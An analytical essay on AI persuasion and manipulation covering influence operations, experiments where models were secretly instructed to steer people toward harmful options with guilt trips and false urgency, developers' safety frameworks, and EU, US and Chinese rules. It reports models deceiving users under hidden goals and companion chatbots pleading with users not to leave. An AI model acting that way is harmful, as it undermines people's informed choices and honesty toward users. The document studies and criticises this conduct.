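Governments that run covert influence operations have strong reasons to use persuasive AI and few scruples about it. Their success is easier to judge if we consider separately what they produced, how many real people saw it, and whether it changed anyone's mind.

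OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations it caught using its models. Its first report covered five operations and rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far material spreads beyond the accounts that posted it. None scored above 2. Tadepalli calls such operations "*hilariously* ineffective", and notes that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. They produced a lot of material, but almost no one read it, so these cases show little about whether it could have changed anyone's mind.

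Tadepalli also mentions a domestic case in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that a slogan from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind. That seems right, but these accounts, like the foreign operations, posted short messages to strangers. None of these cases tested whether a hostile government can persuade people through long conversations.

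### The argument for mass manipulation

The fear that AI will manipulate whole populations rests on six claims:

1. Language models can persuade people.
2. Conversations with them are cheap.
3. The persuader can reach large numbers of people.
4. Enough of those people will engage.
5. The effects last until people act on them.
6. Opponents do not cancel the effects out.

If any step fails, the whole argument is much weaker, and the three critics who wrote about it in autumn 2026 attack different steps.

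Although AI beat expert persuaders in the experiments, Linch puts its overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional, because its influence in the world looks smaller than expert ability would produce. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Linch counts capturing attention, building relationships and founding ideologies as persuasion, while the experiments tested a single conversation. The small effects in the world may also mean that few people have used the models well, rather than that the models lack ability.

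Tadepalli accepts the experimental results but thinks they come from conditions that make persuasion unusually easy. People who volunteer for a study probably don't hold their views very strongly, and they trust the AI as a source by default. The election experiments partly support this, since Americans barely changed their views on Harris and Trump. But chatbots also shifted the views of people who were initially opposed on subjects such as tuition fees or the state pension age. The objection is therefore strongest for national elections and weaker for ballot measures, local planning or purchases, where fewer people have made up their minds.

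Few people dispute that the conversations are cheap. Simon agrees that persuasion is now "dirt cheap", at least in theory, and finding people to talk to accounts for nearly all of the cost.

Simon's main objection is therefore about reach, though he thinks changing people's existing views is even harder than reaching them. The reply is that a growing number of people go to an AI for information without anyone recruiting them. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* cites a Pew survey in which 79% of Americans under 30 said they saw AI summaries at least occasionally when searching, and about half found them somewhat trustworthy.

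The same article gives an example from the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey. When its author asked Google's AI what the Republican Jack Ciattarelli would do about healthcare, the answer cited none of his own pages. Its sources included a trade union federation and Planned Parenthood, which had both endorsed his opponent, Mikie Sherrill. This was one question on one day, and the likely reason was that Ciattarelli's site was hard for software to read. Still, any voters who got this answer would have read an account of his plans based partly on what his opponent's supporters said, without any campaign having to text them.

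For now, the evidence on engagement favors the critics. About 1% of texts led to a conversation. Jessica Alter, a co-founder of the Democratic-aligned group Tech for Campaigns, told NPR that AI is a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate", though she told CBS that some voters who avoid canvassers may be willing to talk with a chatbot. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* describes a hypothetical local candidate whose system engages voters around the clock on social media, where they are already discussing issues such as housing. The Reddit accounts did something similar, and people answered them because they believed they were talking to a person.

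*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, argues that people probably evolved to resist manipulation by strangers, so brief contact with an untrusted party should rarely change what they do. Friends and partners have much more influence, and persuasion is limited by how much time someone can spend with each person. An AI assistant or companion that people use every day for months has that time. The essay gives a 30% chance that such a companion would become possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and the same chance for such an assistant, but calls its numbers "very made-up".

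According to the same essay, a persuader can succeed even though the effects of a conversation fade, which Hackenburg and colleagues found they do by about 85% after several months. The person only needs to come to trust the AI over other sources and return before the effect wears off. This fits a daily assistant much better than a campaign bot, which most people will talk to once. Fading also matters less when the conversation ends in a donation or takes place the day before a vote.

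Opponents' chatbots should cancel out much of the effect if they are equally good. Access may be unequal, however, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn, in a passage quoted by Techdirt, that the corporations, campaigns and states with the most resources could gain most. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertisements in 2026 but gained no obvious benefit from them, while the bots in the table above all worked for the other side. A government that bans its opponents' chatbots, or a company whose own chatbot people already use, faces much less competition.

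### A campaign bot and a slanted chatbot

Multiplying the steps gives a rough idea of the total effect. The numbers below are hypothetical, though those for the campaign bot are close to figures from real campaigns and experiments. The slanted chatbot is an ordinary assistant, used by half of all voters, that slightly favours one party when they ask about the election.

| | Campaign bot | Slanted chatbot |
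|---|---|---|
| Share of voters reached | 40% | 50% |
| Share of those who engage | 1.5% | 20% |
| Effect on the vote among them (percentage points) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Share of the effect that lasts until the vote | 50% | 50% |
| Average effect across all voters (percentage points) | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Votes gained per 10 million voters | 600 | 2,500 |

The slanted chatbot gains about four times as many votes as the campaign bot, even though each of its conversations has only a quarter of the effect. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the larger share of people who talk with it. The campaign bot would gain as many votes if about 6% of the people it texted talked with it.

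The result depends heavily on the subject. If the vote were a referendum on an unfamiliar policy and the campaign bot moved people by 20 points, as chatbots did on tuition fees, it would gain 6,000 votes per 10 million, but the slanted chatbot would presumably have more influence too.

Multiplying also assumes that the people who engage are as persuadable as the paid participants in an experiment. If most people who reply to a campaign's text already support the candidate, the bot has few people to win over, though it might persuade some supporters to vote. A rival with an equally good bot would cancel the 600 votes. It would take another popular chatbot that leans the other way to cancel the slanted chatbot's 2,500 votes, and the models tested so far tend to lean in the same direction.

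Tadepalli wants to know whether the kind of persuasion measured in experiments also works in the world, so he leaves out influence by an AI that controls a platform. His evidence therefore doesn't apply to the slanted chatbot.

### Whether anyone would notice

Successful manipulation may go unnoticed, which would make the lack of visible cases less reassuring. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that only the user sees what a chatbot tells them, so watchdogs can't track it as they can a billboard or a broadcast. The company that runs the chatbot can usually see the conversations, which is how OpenAI finds the operations it bans. But companies can't see what operators do with open models on their own computers, and they have less reason to publicise a slant in their own products. The Reddit accounts ran for months, and the moderators learned of them only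 when the researchers told them.

Secrecy can't explain every null result, however. An operation that moved an election by five points would have had to talk with a great many people or change their views a lot, and pollsters and journalists would have a good chance of noticing. The effects in the table could go unnoticed, because no poll could detect a shift of 2,500 votes in 10 million. A shift that small would change the outcome only if the election were extremely close.

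The slanted chatbot would be easier to investigate than the campaign bot, though its effect on the vote would be just as hard to measure. Anyone could ask the chatbot the same questions about both parties and compare the answers, but the campaign bot's conversations would be stored on the phones of the people it texted and in the campaign's files.

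## Experiments on manipulation and the rules against it

Most of the experiments so far measured how much people changed their minds, but not whether the change was bad for them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people decisions that each had one good option and three bad ones, and told GPT-4o to push some of the people towards a bad option.

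### Steering people towards a bad choice

Each participant worked through three scenarios, either about money or feelings. In the money scenarios, they chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or an online clothes shop for someone with a stated budget. The three bad options were a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist, one that cost more than the budget and had features the person did not need, and one that was cheap at first but came with subscription fees. The emotional scenarios involved low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The good option was to tackle the problem and seek support, and the bad ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

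Participants rated the four options, talked with an agent for at least ten turns and rated them again. The neutral agent had instructions to help. The manipulative agent secretly aimed to steer participants toward one of the bad options, and its prompt offered it 100 points for that option, 50 for another bad option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same goal plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology, such as guilt trips and false urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a bad option or to the best one.

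| Agent | Money: to a bad option | Money: to the best | Feelings: to a bad option | Feelings: to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

People often switched to a bad option even with the neutral agent, so only the difference between the rows can be attributed to manipulation. For financial decisions, that difference is uncertain because the table puts it at about 33 points, while the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one, a difference of 26.5 points. For emotional decisions, it is about 30 points in both the table and the abstract.

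In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, even the manipulative agent without a list of strategies was instructed to consider each participant's personality and its weak points, and to pick a strategy before replying. The finding that the list added almost nothing therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm.

Equipping the manipulative agent with strategies may have made it easier to spot. In the money scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked with the strategy-equipped agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the plain manipulative agent and nobody for the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% mentioned such signs. These figures may be too low, because the researchers did not ask about ulterior motives directly. At least three quarters of participants in every group called their agent helpful.

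Each of the six groups had only about 39 people, and none of them had anything at stake. They were choosing unbranded products for an imaginary customer, and someone spending their own money would probably check whether a tracker existed. The researchers also decided which options were harmful. Their judgment is easy to accept for a fake product, but venting after a quarrel may be the right choice for some people.

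### How often a model manipulates and how often it works

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often a model manipulates users, which researchers call its propensity, and how successfully it does so, which they call its efficacy. For example, if chatbot A pleads with users in 30 of every 100 conversations and changes 2 of their decisions, while chatbot B pleads in only 5 and changes 4, A has a higher propensity but a lower efficacy than B.

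The nine experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investments and food supplements. Gemini 3 Pro had the hidden goal of persuading participants to take a randomly chosen side. In one version, its instructions called for manipulative tactics. In the other, they didn't mention such tactics and prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing information. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or putting part of a bonus towards an investment or a supplement. The funds, supplements and charities were all fictional.

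To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, social pressure and maligning other groups. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the version not told to. Each conversation had at least five replies, so if the tactics were spread at random, about 37% of the second version's five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because the tactics probably cluster in certain conversations.

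Using these tactics more than three times as often made no detectable difference to the outcomes on policy. Both versions changed more opinions and won more petition signatures than the one-sided cards the control group read. On other subjects, the instruction to manipulate sometimes made the model more persuasive, strengthening more people's existing preferences about investments and reversing more people's preferences about supplements.

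Some tactics may even backfire. Participants were less likely to move in the model's direction when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. But the model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

A developer therefore can't estimate harm by counting tactics in transcripts, although counting is much cheaper than running experiments with thousands of people. Akbulut and colleagues regard an attempt to bypass someone's judgement as a harm in itself, even when it fails, so in their view a low success rate doesn't show that a model is harmless. A developer also can't assume that results from one country hold elsewhere. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

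### The Shanghai tests

The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran a test of similar size that is harder to interpret. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes conversations between 8,913 people and models that posed as helpful assistants while arguing against each person's initial view. Topics included nuclear energy, gene editing of unborn babies and AI in court decisions. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after the conversation. The share who moved in the intended direction ranged from 41.1% for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B to 63.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

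Even a one-point movement counted as success, and the report describes no control group, so random changes in people's answers inflate the success rates. Someone who starts at 1, for example, can only stay there or move up. With Qwen, about 28% of people moved the wrong way, which suggests that much of the movement was noise. The ranking of the models is more informative than the percentages because the same problem affects all of their results.

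The laboratory also had models persuade another model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 93.7% of these conversations, far more often than with people, so simulated users would be a poor substitute for human participants. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update, tested ten newer models only on other models and found success rates from 82% to 99%. The researchers also trained two small Qwen models to hold their position, which reduced the average opinion shift by about 60% in one and 49% in the other. Such training could help an AI agent resist a seller's pitch, but it doesn't protect people from persuasion.

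### Whether persuasion belongs in a safety framework

The largest developers publish frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, OpenAI decided to stop checking models for persuasion and manipulation before release and to monitor for them afterwards instead.

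The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that, under the new framework, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion fits the last requirement badly because a shift in opinion usually fades and a rival can answer a false claim, whereas nobody can recall a released virus. It is also hard to say what score on a persuasion test should stop a release. Models already beat expert debaters in text without any visible effect on an election, so a threshold set at expert level would have blocked models that seem to have done little damage to elections.

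The main argument against OpenAI's decision is that monitoring starts only once people are using the model. Monitoring works best against operations that leave a trail of accounts and fake articles, and less well when persuasion happens in ordinary-looking conversations. It also can't measure how many people changed their minds, since that requires a control group. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators. If so, the company has left the problem to people who cannot test a model before its release.

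Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Under the current version, 3.1, of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to write and internally approve a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

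Google calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of a model that reaches it, because manipulation does its damage slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI could have given the same reasons for leaving persuasion out. The companies seem to disagree more about whether a slow danger needs a test before release than about how dangerous persuasion is.

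The threshold is also hard to apply. Researchers can't ethically cause severe harm, so Google must extrapolate from experiments with invented supplements and small bonuses. When judging the remaining risk, Google may also take into account that other companies' models can do the same with weaker safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, considers the update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else.

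Manipulation was still one of the framework's categories in October 2026, when Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. According to the report's summary, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and the ability to evade oversight. Manipulation was not among the thresholds listed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of the risk of manipulation.

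A manipulation threshold concerns how well a model can manipulate, so having one does not by itself make a model refuse to try. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would try by asking them to argue for things such as joining an extremist group. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, although Google had a manipulation threshold and OpenAI did not.

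OpenAI signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess.

### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act also contains an outright ban on some manipulation, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU, and a violation has four elements:

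1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

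All four conditions must be met. The first, like propensity, concerns what the system does, and the other three concern its effects on people. The article therefore does not prohibit a chatbot that constantly tries to manipulate people but fails, or one that manipulates people into buying slightly worse headphones.

The table applies the elements to a companion that pleads with a user to stay, a shopping assistant that hides who is paying for its advice, and a political bot that argues by citing many facts. No court has ruled on these examples, so the entries are only an interpretation of the text.

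| | Pleading companion | Hidden sponsored advice | Fact-heavy political bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably | Yes | Not if the facts are true and the aim is open |
| Impaired decision | Possibly | Probably | Unlikely |
| Different decision | Stays longer | Buys another product | May vote differently |
| Significant harm | Only if it builds up | Depends on the product | Hard to show |

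The companion's plea appeals to guilt or loneliness, so it probably counts as a manipulative technique. But in the farewell experiment, even the most effective message kept people for less than two minutes, which is not significant harm. A case would need evidence of worse harm, such as a user losing sleep and friends over months of such pleas. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. That ban could protect a child, but it may not cover an adult who is only lonely.

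Hidden sponsorship is the clearest case of deception. In the book experiment, persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored title. That looks like a material distortion, but choosing an unwanted novel does no serious harm. If the assistant steered people with debts towards an expensive loan, all four elements could be present. European consumer law is more useful for ordinary products because it already prohibits undisclosed paid promotion in many forms, and a regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm.

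The political bot is probably legal, however many votes it changes, as long as its facts are true and it discloses whom it works for, because giving voters evidence does not impair their ability to decide. Knowingly using invented statistics would be deceptive, but someone would still have to show that a changed vote is a significant harm, and to whom. The Act mainly deals with such systems by classing AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight instead of a ban.

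### The Commission's guidelines and enforcement

The European Commission published guidelines on the banned practices in February 2025. They don't bind the courts, but they clarify some of the wording. The most important clarification concerns the word "purposefully", which seems to require that a company intend to manipulate. According to the guidelines, the ban can also apply when a system learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to. For example, a companion chatbot that learned to plead with users because pleading kept them online could still fall under the ban, even if no employee wrote the lines.

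The guidelines also separate manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's ability to choose. Harm may be physical, psychological or financial. In one of their examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not banned, because the discomfort of quitting is not significant harm. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself, as Akbulut and colleagues do, would still object to it.

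Since August 2025, the national authorities that enforce the ban have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By the end of that year, none had announced a fine for manipulation. Several countries were late to appoint an authority. A violation is also hard to prove, because an investigator needs to know what the user would have decided without the chatbot, and a single user's complaint provides no control group for comparison.

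Regulators have found other laws easier to use. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million because the company lacked a legal basis for processing users' data and did not check their ages properly. The authority did not have to show that the chatbot had manipulated anyone.

### California, China and the Federal Trade Commission

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and mostly sets procedures. Operators must tell users that they are talking with an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early version of the bill would also have required operators to prevent chatbots from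 encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement, so the final law does not directly address a chatbot that pleads with an adult not to leave the conversation.

China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI. The draft required providers of emotional companions to make leaving easy and not to obstruct users who want to leave. It also prohibited "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Because these provisions target the conduct itself, a regulator would not have to prove significant harm before acting against a companion that pleads with users to stay. They also give officials much more room to decide what counts as a trap or an unreasonable decision.

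The US Federal Trade Commission has no special law on AI manipulation and relies on its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how they make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. These orders gather information and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In a deception case, the commission has to show that a company misled reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A shopping assistant that hides who pays for its advice would be an obvious target, whatever it sells.
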